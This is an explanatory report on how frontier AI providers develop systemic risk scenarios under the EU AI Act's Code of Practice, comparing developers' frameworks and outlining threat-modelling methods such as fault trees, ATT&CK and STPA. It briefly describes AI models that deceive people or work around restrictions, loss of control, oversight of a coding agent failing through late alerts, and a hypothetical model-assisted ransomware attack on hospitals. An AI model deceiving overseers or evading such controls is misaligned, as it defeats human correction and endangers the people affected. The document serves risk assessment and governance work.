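# Standard methods for developing systemic risk scenarios for general-purpose AI

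## Systemic risk scenarios and the rules that call for them

A systemic risk scenario describes how one of the most capable AI models could cause harm on a large scale. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires the companies that make such models to assess and reduce the risks they pose. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others have signed a Code of Practice that commits them to writing scenarios as an early step, but they can largely choose how to write them. Older safety fields have methods for this kind of work. It is an open question how well those methods carry over to AI, and whether every company should have to use the same ones.

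### Models, providers and systemic risk

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. For example, the model behind a chatbot may also draft contracts or write software. As a rough test, the European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The provider is the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market, wherever the company is headquartered.

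Only the most capable of these models carry systemic risk as the Act defines it. Under Article 3(65), the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the businesses that build on it and their customers. The harm may be to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

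The capability requirement excludes more risks than the word "systemic" suggests. A fraud that a much older and weaker model could support just as well is arguably outside the definition, however many people lose money. A scenario therefore has to depend on a capability of the frontier model that weaker models lack.

Capability is hard to define in a statute, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure in the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models. In a statement reproduced beside the Code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the Code's drafting said they had written for only about 5 to 15 providers. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the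 Commission to update it or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. The number of providers matters for any standard method, because a procedure that occupies a panel of specialists for weeks is reasonable to ask of a dozen very rich companies, but much less so of a hundred ordinary ones.

### From a risk to a scenario

The Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A bare category such as "cyber offence" is hard to assess because nobody can put a probability on it. A scenario gives the assessor something definite to assess.

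Suppose five criminals have some experience of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) but cannot find new software flaws themselves. They use a stolen business account to access the model. They have it search a patient-records program used by many hospitals, and it finds a flaw unknown to the program's maker. The model then writes code to exploit the flaw, and within a week the group has locked the records of forty hospitals. The hospitals cancel operations, and some patients die.

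An assessor could now try to find out how many such groups exist, how often they attempt such attacks, whether the model can find flaws of that kind, whether the provider would notice the stolen account, and whether the group could have bought the flaw from someone else and managed without the model. The last question concerns the baseline, the level of risk without the model. The model's uplift is the increase in risk it causes above that baseline. If the attacker is an intelligence service instead of the five criminals, the uplift may be smaller because such a service can find flaws unaided, but the possible damage is greater. If the model attacks the hospitals of its own accord, with no humans involved, the scenario falls under a different risk, loss of control.

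The Code's glossary defines a systemic risk scenario as "a scenario in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise", which is close to circular. The Code does not explicitly require a scenario to state who acts, by what steps and who suffers, though that is a sensible reading of what the later stages need.

### The Code of Practice

The Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on 10 July 2025. Of its three chapters, the one on safety and security is for models with systemic risk. That chapter (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) has ten commitments, most of which contain several numbered measures.

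Signing the Code is voluntary. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission says that it and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. It promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they demonstrated compliance another way. It lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

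Signing the Code does not settle whether a company complies with the Act. Samwald and colleagues wrote into the Code's objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A company that does not sign is still bound by the Act's duties and must show by other means that it meets them. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* that the Code also informs how the Commission judges those other means. In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the chapter, as a minimum standard of practice, might shape expectations for frontier AI worldwide.

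The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older ones into compliance, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Its powers include demanding documents, obtaining access to models for evaluation and requiring corrective measures. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

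Before a signatory places a model on the market, it has to work through identification, analysis and acceptance. Identification begins with a list. The signatory compiles the risks that its model might pose, drawing on the five kinds of harm in the Act's definition, and works out which of them are systemic. Whatever the outcome of that exercise, Appendix 1.4 puts four specified risks on the list:

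- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, from a model that enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons easier for a novice to build;
- loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated cyber-attacks that a model makes possible, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
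- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

The signatory then develops scenarios for every risk on the list, which completes identification. Analysis has five parts, which may overlap and repeat: gathering background information that does not depend on the model, testing the model, modelling the risk, estimating it, and monitoring the model once it is on the market. At the acceptance stage, the signatory compares the results with criteria it set beforehand. It may proceed if the risks are acceptable; otherwise, it adds safeguards and returns to identification.

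### How many scenarios, and how detailed

Measure 2.2, the provision on scenarios, is one sentence long. It commits signatories to writing scenarios for each risk they have identified, and requires only that their number and level of detail be "appropriate". It sets no minimum number and includes no template or list of required contents. Other parts of the chapter are more specific, giving 20 business days as a suitable minimum period for most model evaluations and specifying encryption of at least 256-bit strength for model parameters.

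Nearly everything therefore depends on the word "appropriate". The glossary, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, defines an appropriate measure as one "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether it uses best practice, the state of the art, or something even more innovative. "Best practice" means what providers of these models accept among themselves as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks at a given time. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice.

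Under the definition of best practice, the regulated companies decide what qualifies. If they have no shared view on how to write a scenario, there is no best practice to follow, and if they come to share a rather thin approach and accept it as the best available, that approach qualifies. An outsider can more easily appeal to the state of the art, because a method in a research paper may belong to the forefront of the field whether or not any provider uses it. In the Code's opening recitals, signatories also recognise that appropriate measures will "often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. This probably does not oblige anyone to use a particular method for scenarios, because "often" is a weak basis for enforcement and someone would first have to establish what the state of the art in scenario-writing is.

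There are decent reasons for the looseness. The Act ties the effort of assessment to the size of the risk, and a fixed quota of scenarios would be too high for some risks and too low for others. The drafters also acknowledged in the recitals that the best methods in this field are still unsettled, and they wanted to leave room for providers to find better ones. The drawback is that two providers can meet Measure 2.2 with documents that have little in common. GovAI already finds that evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare across providers because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Scenarios will probably vary more, because they are prose, whereas model evaluations at least produce scores.

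### What depends on the scenario

A loosely written scenario would do little damage if it stayed in a drawer, but several later steps rest on it.

Measure 3.3 requires signatories to model each systemic risk with methods that are at least state of the art, and to build on the scenarios from Measure 2.2. The glossary describes risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. Many people call this threat modelling, but the drafters avoided that term because it already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Oddly, the modelling must be at least state of the art, but the scenarios it builds on need only be appropriate. Even skilled modelling will not recover a route to harm that the scenarios left out.

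Measure 3.4 then commits signatories to estimating the probability and severity of harm, again using methods that are at least state of the art and taking into account everything from the identification stage. Providers may choose the format. For example, they may call a risk "moderate", place it on a grid as unlikely but high-impact, or give a range of percentages against a range of damage in euros. In any format, the estimate is only as informative as the description of the event. Other experts can dispute an estimate of two percent for the attack on forty hospitals much more easily than the same estimate for "cyber offence", because nobody knows what would count as "cyber offence" happening.

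The scenario also affects how much effort testers must put into elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full abilities. A model that fails a hacking task at the first attempt may succeed with more computing time, better tools or some extra training, so a test that stops at the first attempt understates the danger. Under Appendix 3.2, Signatories must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the relevant scenario. They must also at least match the tools and software they expect to surround the model in ordinary use. For the hospital attack, testers must give the model whatever five moderately skilled criminals could give it. If the attacker were an intelligence service, they would have to match a far better equipped team. Elicitation must be at least state of the art in every case, so a provider cannot excuse careless testing by imagining an incompetent attacker.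 Still, "state of the art" is open to dispute, and a specific attacker with known resources is a much more concrete standard.

Finally, scenarios help determine which evaluation and reporting duties apply to a new model. Under Appendix 2.2, a provider may class a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model for a particular risk if it meets three conditions. The provider must reasonably foresee no materially different scenario for the new model. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on benchmarks (standard tests) of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk, though the provider may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. And the provider must know of no other difference that would make the new model materially riskier. A model with this status needs no independent external evaluation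 for that risk, and the provider need not offer outside evaluators free access to it after release. If the status holds for every identified risk, the provider also need not update its report to the AI Office every six months.

The condition about scenarios gives providers an unfortunate incentive to be vague, because whether a new scenario is "materially different" depends on how they described the old ones. If the file on the earlier model contains only the line "criminals use the model to attack infrastructure", almost nothing that a newer model makes possible will look different from it. A provider that wrote down the attackers, their tools and their steps will notice changes much sooner, and will then have more work to do. The incentive is limited, because the benchmark scores do not depend on anyone's wording.

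Scenarios constrain the final release decision less. For the four specified risks, signatories judge acceptability with the help of risk tiers, which they must define in terms of what the model can do. They may also include risk estimates in a tier's definition. A provider could define a tier as "finds unknown flaws in widely used software without help" and apply it largely on the basis of test results. It would still have to consider its scenarios and estimates when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but it could choose how much weight to give them.

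### What the AI Office sees

A signatory reports its work in the Model Report, the document on a model's systemic risks that it gives the AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on the market. Under Measure 7.3, the assessment part must describe the results of the signatory's risk modelling, give its risk estimates with a justification, and explain its assumptions about how people will use the model. The signatory must also include all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

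The AI Office sees a provider's scenarios only to the extent that they appear in the modelling results, because the provider does not have to report them as a separate item. The provider must describe how it identified its risks, but that requirement refers to Measure 2.1, on the list of risks, and not to Measure 2.2, on scenarios. No measure expressly requires the provider to list the scenarios it considered and rejected.

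This leaves a gap for supervisors, because an official who reads three well-modelled scenarios can check those three but cannot tell whether the company dropped a fourth, worse one because it was far-fetched or inconvenient, or never thought of it. Measure 7.3 extends to "any information relevant to understanding" the results, which an official could stretch to cover discarded scenarios. Under Measure 10.1, signatories also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment so that they can produce them on request. But the official has to know to ask, and a company that kept no record of discarded scenarios could argue that a passing idea at a workshop was never a key decision.

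### Four methods

Four methods could supply what Measure 2.2 does not specify. Threat modelling breaks a scenario into the steps by which the model could lead to the harm, so that assessors can examine each step separately. Historical incident analysis covers past incidents, including the serious incidents that signatories must report under Commitment 9, and near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Expert elicitation, which is unrelated to model elicitation, is a structured procedure for obtaining and combining specialists' judgements of probability, mostly where data are scarce. Stress-testing checks whether the conclusion that a model is safe still holds under severe but plausible assumptions. It fits well with the safety margins that signatories must apply and with their duty under Measure 7.2 to state when their justification would no longer hold.

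The Code requires threat modelling, which it calls risk modelling, but has no separate measure for stress-testing. Measure 3.1 includes expert panels and reviews of incident databases only as examples, in a list of eight ways to gather background information that also includes web searches and literature reviews. The entry on experts covers ordinary interviews as well as panels and does not mention probabilities. Signatories must consider serious incidents and near misses when they compile their list of risks under Measure 2.1, but they can do so without studying the record systematically. Nothing in the Code expressly obliges them to consult an outside expert before they assign a probability to a scenario.

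## What AI developers publish about their scenarios

Most large AI developers publish a safety framework, which is a company policy on severe risks and how the company will respond to them. Some also publish reports that apply the policy to particular models. Outsiders have to judge current practice from these documents because signatories give their full Model Reports to the AI Office, not the public.

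Anthropic and OpenAI now keep their own policies separate from the documents they write to satisfy the law. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is voluntary and concerns only the most extreme harms. It commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. A separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers California's law on frontier AI and other regulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes the framework the company maintains under the Code. When OpenAI (2026) released this summary on 28 May, it said its older, voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was still the foundation of its approach.

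Two outside assessments from late 2025 cover more companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks for the research group SaferAI. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute compared frameworks with the wording of the Code and found no public framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Mistral AI, a French signatory of the Code, had promised a framework at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, but Stelling and colleagues list it among six companies that had not delivered one. Cohere in Canada, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Naver in South Korea had published theirs.

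### Five developers compared

In the table below, the entries for Anthropic and OpenAI come from the companies' own 2026 documents. Those for Google DeepMind, Meta and Cohere come from the two assessments, and "not assessed" means neither assessment covered the point.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4; Risk Report, August 2026 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, July 2025 | Framework as scored in 2025 |
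| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research; cyber offence in a separate document | All four that the Code specifies | CBRN, cyber offence, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Cyber offence, chemical and biological weapons | Leaves out radiological, nuclear and autonomy risks |
| Actor named | Yes, from science graduates to well-funded teams | In part: novices, experts, "small organizations" | Not assessed | Not in the cyber scenario discussed below | Not assessed |
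| Steps to harm shown | Pathways for misalignment, stages for novel weapons | No, only capabilities by tier | No | Yes, in outline | No |
| Severity defined | For novel weapons, harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident | No | Yes, as a list of outcomes | Ratings from low to very high |
| Method described | Criteria, evidence and reasoning for each threat model | Sources of information, but no procedure | General definition only | Yes, from the outcome back to its causes | In outline |
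| Experts identified | Outside reviewers only | By type only | Not assessed | Workshops with experts | Not assessed |
| Rejected scenarios disclosed | Selection criteria only | No | Little or no explanation of excluded risks | Selection criteria only | Whole risks, with a reason |

Even where two companies both fill a cell, the entries may not be comparable. OpenAI asks whether a model helps novices create known biological or chemical threats, and its baseline is the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, and asks whether the model could replace a scarce world-leading specialist. Its baseline is the best AI models of 2023. Uplift measured from 2021 includes whatever AI models added over the next two years, so the same model could look more dangerous against OpenAI's baseline than against Anthropic's.

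Definitions of severity vary even within one company. OpenAI's voluntary framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its document for regulators includes harms of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. The ransomware attack on forty hospitals could easily meet the second definition but not the first. OpenAI justifies the difference by saying that the documents serve different purposes, and that the voluntary one is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks.

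The law has probably widened what OpenAI covers. Fortune (2025) reported that the company removed manipulation from its voluntary framework in April 2025 and said it would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring instead. The 2026 document includes manipulation again, presumably because the Code specifies it, but OpenAI gives it no tiers and calls its approach exploratory. The company states that it currently estimates probability and severity only for the other three risks, although the Code does not exempt manipulation from these estimates.

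Anthropic's reports are much more detailed than its policy. The misalignment section of its August *Risk Report* (2026) describes specific pathways to catastrophe, assesses the risk of each, and bases its overall conclusion on numbered claims, one of which is that the threat modelling is sufficient. OpenAI's framework contains no comparable argument that its scenarios are complete enough. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

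The same report includes a scenario that was discovered late. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, which roughly 50,000 people could access. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that a malicious actor could probably have got a job with one of the vendors that supplied workers for these platforms. This scenario specifies both an actor and a route to an unfiltered model, which most frameworks do not do for any risk.

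### Cyber offence at three companies

OpenAI sorts the cyber abilities of models into three tiers. A Tier 1 model gives about as much help as public resources, or some material technical help with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model removes the obstacles that keep small organisations from attacking at scale, for example by running whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws. A model is in Tier 3 if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

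Meta starts from an outcome it wants to prevent, such as the automated compromise of a company-sized network that follows best practice, with fully updated software and extra login checks. Stelling and colleagues reproduce the scenario for this outcome, in which the model breaks in, finds sensitive data, extracts it, gains higher privileges and moves from machine to machine. The aim might be ransom or the theft of trade secrets, and the attack costs much less than similar services on the black market. Meta then names an ability that would make this possible, which is reliably solving complex hacking exercises at a professional level.

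Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyber offence, and the August Risk Report leaves it out of the core threat models. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this odd but understands the argument that cyber-attacks are not catastrophic enough on their own. Anthropic does cover the risk in its compliance framework, which it describes as having capability tiers. It also publishes cases of real misuse. In its September 2026 threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) assigns group designations to attackers and tries to judge how much a model increased the speed, scale and depth of their operations. These cases are evidence about actual attackers, whereas OpenAI's tiers and Meta's scenarios concern what a model could do.

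The attack on the forty hospitals fits OpenAI's Tier 2 fairly well, because the group is small and the model finds and exploits the flaw. It would point to Tier 3 if the model needed no human help and could do the same to many hardened systems. The attack matches Meta's scenario only if the hospitals were well protected and the model ran the attack from start to finish. Meta would also consider whether the model "uniquely" enabled the outcome. No threshold in Anthropic's voluntary policy applies to the attack.

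Readers can roughly compare the abilities that worry OpenAI and Meta, since both companies look for attacks on defended targets that are automated from start to finish. Readers can't compare the likelihood of such attacks, because neither framework includes an estimate of how many groups would try one or how often they would succeed. The baselines also differ, since OpenAI's lowest tier refers to public resources and Meta's scenario refers to black-market prices.

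### How outsiders rate the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria are grouped under four headings, each worth a quarter of the total: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Within each heading, the researchers weighted the criteria by how important they judged them to be. A criterion scores 0% if the framework does not mention it and 100% if the company meets it to the highest possible standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

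Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Companies rank differently on risk modelling, the part closest to writing scenarios. Meta leads with 41%, followed by xAI with 31%, and the other ten score between 4% and 29%. Modelling is only one of three parts of risk identification, so a company can do comparatively well overall without publishing any scenarios.

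Meta, which has not signed the Code, received the highest mark for modelling because it committed to mapping the causal pathways to each catastrophic outcome and published the resulting scenarios. xAI scored well for setting out five critical steps in making a biological or chemical weapon. The Future of Life Institute was more critical, noting that xAI restricts the model's help at these steps but does not combine them into scenarios. xAI names outside organisations that helped define the steps, including RAND and SecureBio. The institute found no list of scenarios, specific modelling method or complete risk model in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

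None of the twelve companies published a probability or severity score for a risk model. Cohere ranked last overall but first for setting priorities by likelihood and severity, though it rates general kinds of harm rather than scenarios. Nvidia multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, also with no apparent link to particular scenarios.

The two assessments disagree about companies' search for unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues gave every company 10% or less on this measure because they found no firm process for discovering new kinds of risk. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with expert workshops that look for new outcomes and scenarios, and Google DeepMind with a promise to keep assessing other areas. Whether a workshop or a promise counts as a process is a matter of judgement, so a score of 10% implies too much precision.

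The SaferAI scores have other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They measure whether a framework contains a commitment, so a company can score well with a badly designed process or one it does not follow. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third overall. Anthropic's score is out of date because it is based on a May 2025 policy that the company rewrote in February 2026. The rewrite introduced the Risk Reports, but the researchers would not have counted those because they scored only frameworks.

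### Substance and disclosure

A company whose framework contains no scenarios may have written poor ones, or it may be keeping good ones private. OpenAI states that it develops risk scenarios and tests its models against them, but its public summary contains none. The AI Office may see some of them. Stelling and colleagues concede that, without independent audits, outsiders cannot distinguish a company with strong practices and sparse documents from one with weak practices and detailed documents.

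Other differences would remain even if every company published everything. OpenAI's assessment lacks an estimate for manipulation, and Google DeepMind's lacks a definition of "severe harm", unless the company has one that it has not published. Using a baseline of 2021 rather than 2023 also changes an assessment's result. Missing steps, unnamed experts and absent lists of rejected scenarios are harder to interpret, because the companies may have recorded this information without publishing it.

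Outside review can narrow the uncertainty a little. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the misalignment section in the internal version of Anthropic's August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers call their review relatively lightweight, and they saw only the report itself.

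Developers defend the variety in their methods mainly by saying that the field is young. Anthropic argues that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations are needed to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks for strong arguments instead of fixed tests. It accepts that companies may then disagree about what makes a good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. It also favours flexible minimum standards in its proposals for US legislation, rather than particular technical approaches that might soon be obsolete.

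Companies have responded to the same immaturity in opposite ways. Cohere leaves out autonomy risks because it finds the studies of them methodologically weak. OpenAI includes loss of control and labels most of its tiers exploratory, so critics can dispute what it has published. For nuclear weapons, OpenAI cites a more specific obstacle, which is that much of the relevant information is classified and nobody can study the threat fully outside a classified setting.

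Anthropic lists legal and contractual duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as reasons for withholding detail. It promises to mark every redaction in its Risk Reports and to try to justify each one briefly. Public safety is a much stronger reason to withhold the steps of a biological attack than to withhold how many scenarios a company rejected or what procedure its experts followed, since neither of those would help an attacker much.

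## Threat modelling: tracing the steps from a model to a harm

Three of the five developers compared above publish no steps between what a model can do and the harm they want to prevent. Threat modelling supplies those steps. An assessor writes down what starts the chain of events, what has to happen next, which safeguards could stop it and who would be harmed.

In cybersecurity, "threat modelling" implies an attacker. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) therefore uses the term for the part of risk modelling that deals with people who intend harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses "risk pathway modeling" instead, because some AI risks have no attacker. Developers use "threat modelling" more loosely, and Anthropic applies it to misaligned models as well as to weapons.

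### What goes in and what comes out

An assessor needs to know what the model can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do unprompted (its propensities), such as deceiving people or working around restrictions. The assessor also needs to know who can access the model and what the model itself can access, such as the internet or a company's code. Finally, the assessor needs to identify the actors who might misuse the model and the vulnerable targets they might choose.

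Current safety frameworks focus on capabilities. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue that a capability is only a source of risk, and that the frameworks often miss how attackers behave, whom they target and how the harm comes about. For example, a highly capable hacking model available only to a few vetted defenders may add less risk than a mediocre one that thousands of criminals can use against poorly defended targets.

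Threat modelling produces a chain of events. According to Touzet and colleagues, a well-formed scenario specifies the initial threat, the preconditions, the intermediate events in causal order, the points where a safeguard may succeed or fail, and the final harm. It also helps to ask what finding would make each step less believable. For example, a tester can check the claim "the model finds an unknown flaw in hospital software within a week", but "the model helps criminals" is too vague to check because almost anything would count as help.

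*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) places "propagation operators" between the steps, which most chains lack. These are the mechanisms by which a harm grows or changes as it moves through society. For example, small harms may accumulate, or many organisations may rely on similar models and fail in the same way at the same time. This is useful under the AI Act because a systemic risk must be able to spread at scale, which a chain that ends with one locked computer does not show.

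### Working backwards and forwards

A fault tree starts from the harm and works back to its causes. The analyst joins the causes with AND where all of them are necessary and with OR where any one is enough. Suppose the harm is that a hospital operator loses its patient records for a week. Attackers must get in, either with stolen passwords (A) or through an unknown flaw (B). They must also reach the records system (C). Finally, the backups must fail, either because the attackers reach them too (D) or because nobody has kept them up to date (E). In symbols, the harm occurs if

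(A or B) and C and (D or E).

Multiplying this out gives four combinations: ACD, ACE, BCD and BCE. Engineers call these minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the harm. Touzet and colleagues recommend using them to decide what to study first. C appears in all four, so a defence that reliably stops attackers from reaching the records system blocks every route in the tree. The tree also helps in assessing uplift. If the model is good at finding flaws (B) but the criminals can easily buy passwords (A), the model helps them less than its test score would suggest.

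In an event tree, the analyst works in the other direction, starting with an initiating event and asking a series of yes-or-no questions about what follows. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a company releases a model that can devise very convincing phishing (messages that trick people into giving attackers access). The analyst then asks whether anyone adapts it for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method and, if not, whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread power failure. Three questions give at most 2³ = 8 outcomes and ten give at most 1,024, although many branches stop early.

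Analysts use a fault tree to find the causes of a harm that somebody has already named, while an event tree may lead them to a harm that nobody had in mind. They can join the two trees around one central event, with causes on the left and consequences on the right, in what safety engineers call a bow-tie. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors trace pathways in both directions, partly to check completeness, because any pathway they find only by working backwards is one that the forward analysis missed.

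Neither tree accounts well for attackers who learn from failure. Touzet and colleagues point out that a criminal who fails a hundred times, unlike a faulty valve, may do better at the next attempt. A simple tree treats each attempt as independent, so it understates the danger from a persistent attacker.

### Attack-stage models

Security specialists use attack trees, a version of the fault tree, to set out the ways an intruder could reach a goal. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) considered using them in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI's study of AI-assisted hacking, but decided against it. They explain that an attack tree describes one particular network, and a model's effect varies greatly between networks. Data on specific set-ups are also scarce, and a detailed tree would require more expert judgements than anyone could collect.

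Murray and colleagues instead used an attack-stage model. The best known are the Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, and ATT&CK, from the non-profit organisation MITRE. ATT&CK divides attacks into 14 tactics, which are aims an intruder may have during an attack, from reconnaissance to the final impact. For each tactic, it lists techniques, which are known ways of achieving that aim. Murray and colleagues chose ATT&CK because its larger set of categories fits both a beginner's short attack and a state's long one.

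Attackers may use the 14 tactics out of order, repeat some and skip others. To get a chain they could analyse, Murray and colleagues kept a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail, and assumed that each tactic either succeeds or fails completely. These simplifications leave out partial success, such as stealing half a database, and steps that make an attack easier but are not necessary. They combined techniques with AND, OR and CHOICE, using CHOICE where an attacker can try only one of several methods.

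Attack-stage models also stop too early for some purposes. Their last tactic covers what the intruder does to the victim's systems and data, so they leave out the harm that follows for people outside the network, such as a patient whose operation comes too late. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that cyber-attacks can kill people, but for simplicity they measure all harm in US dollars.

### Accidents without an attacker

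System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for analysing accidents that no single failure explains. Its users assume that a controller has to keep a system within safe limits, and that an accident happens when that control is inadequate. The controller may be a person, a team, a computer program or an AI agent, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025).

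The analysis has four steps. First, the analyst lists the losses that stakeholders want to avoid and the hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss if surrounding conditions are bad enough. Second, the analyst diagrams who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. Third, the analyst examines how each control action could be unsafe. Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios that explain why an unsafe action might occur.

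The third step is the most mechanical and probably the most useful. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) lists four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. Take a supervisor at an AI company who can pause a coding agent:

- the supervisor does not pause the agent when it is doing damage;
- the supervisor pauses it, and the pause itself does damage, perhaps by leaving a security update half-finished;
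- the pause comes too late, or in the wrong order relative to other actions;
- the pause ends too soon, or lasts too long.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) stresses that harm can arise even when every component behaves as intended. In the third case, the monitoring and the pause button work and the supervisor is competent, but the alert arrives half an hour after the agent has finished. A fault tree built around component failures could easily miss this case.

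In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) tried the approach on a generic AI developer that uses a coding agent on its own software. They reconstructed the set-up from public documents and identified six losses and eight hazards, one of which is that safeguards do not match the actual abilities of the model in use. They then used a related method for reviewing early designs to look for gaps in the published control structure. The documents identify somebody who can widen a model's deployment before an audit but nobody who can narrow it, and they do not specify who assesses catastrophic risk. Carlucci and colleagues recognise that companies may well have filled these gaps internally. Still, the exercise produced specific questions that an official could put to a company and that could not have been found by testing the model.

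The results of STPA depend heavily on the analyst. Different people would plausibly draw different control structures from the same documents and find different hazards, and Carlucci and colleagues present their results as one defensible application of the method. Barrett and colleagues have worked out their framework only for a simple arrangement of controller and controlled process, without multiple agents or self-modifying systems, and they leave open whether it would apply to AI far more capable than today's.

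### Choosing which scenarios to model

All these methods develop a scenario once somebody has chosen it. The choice is hard because the possibilities multiply. In their general method, Murray and colleagues divide each kind of risk by actor, target and vector (the type of attack). For cyber offence they start from five levels of attacker, ranging from hobbyists to the most capable states, sixteen sectors of critical infrastructure and seven types of attack:

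5 × 16 × 7 = 560 combinations.

A fourth division with only three values, such as weak, average and strong defences, would raise the total to 1,680. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues dropped defence level as a separate division because it largely follows from the target, and dropped intent because it follows from the actor and the attack. They also sorted the sectors into four groups, which would reduce the total to 140 if the seven types of attack stayed the same.

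They then favoured scenarios that had been common in the past, discarded unrealistic ones, kept only those where they expected AI to make a real difference, and removed near-duplicates. Nine scenarios remained, including phishing by amateurs, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites, and espionage by a leading state. The team kept both the small and large versions, despite their similarity, to see whether AI lets the same attackers move up to better-defended victims.

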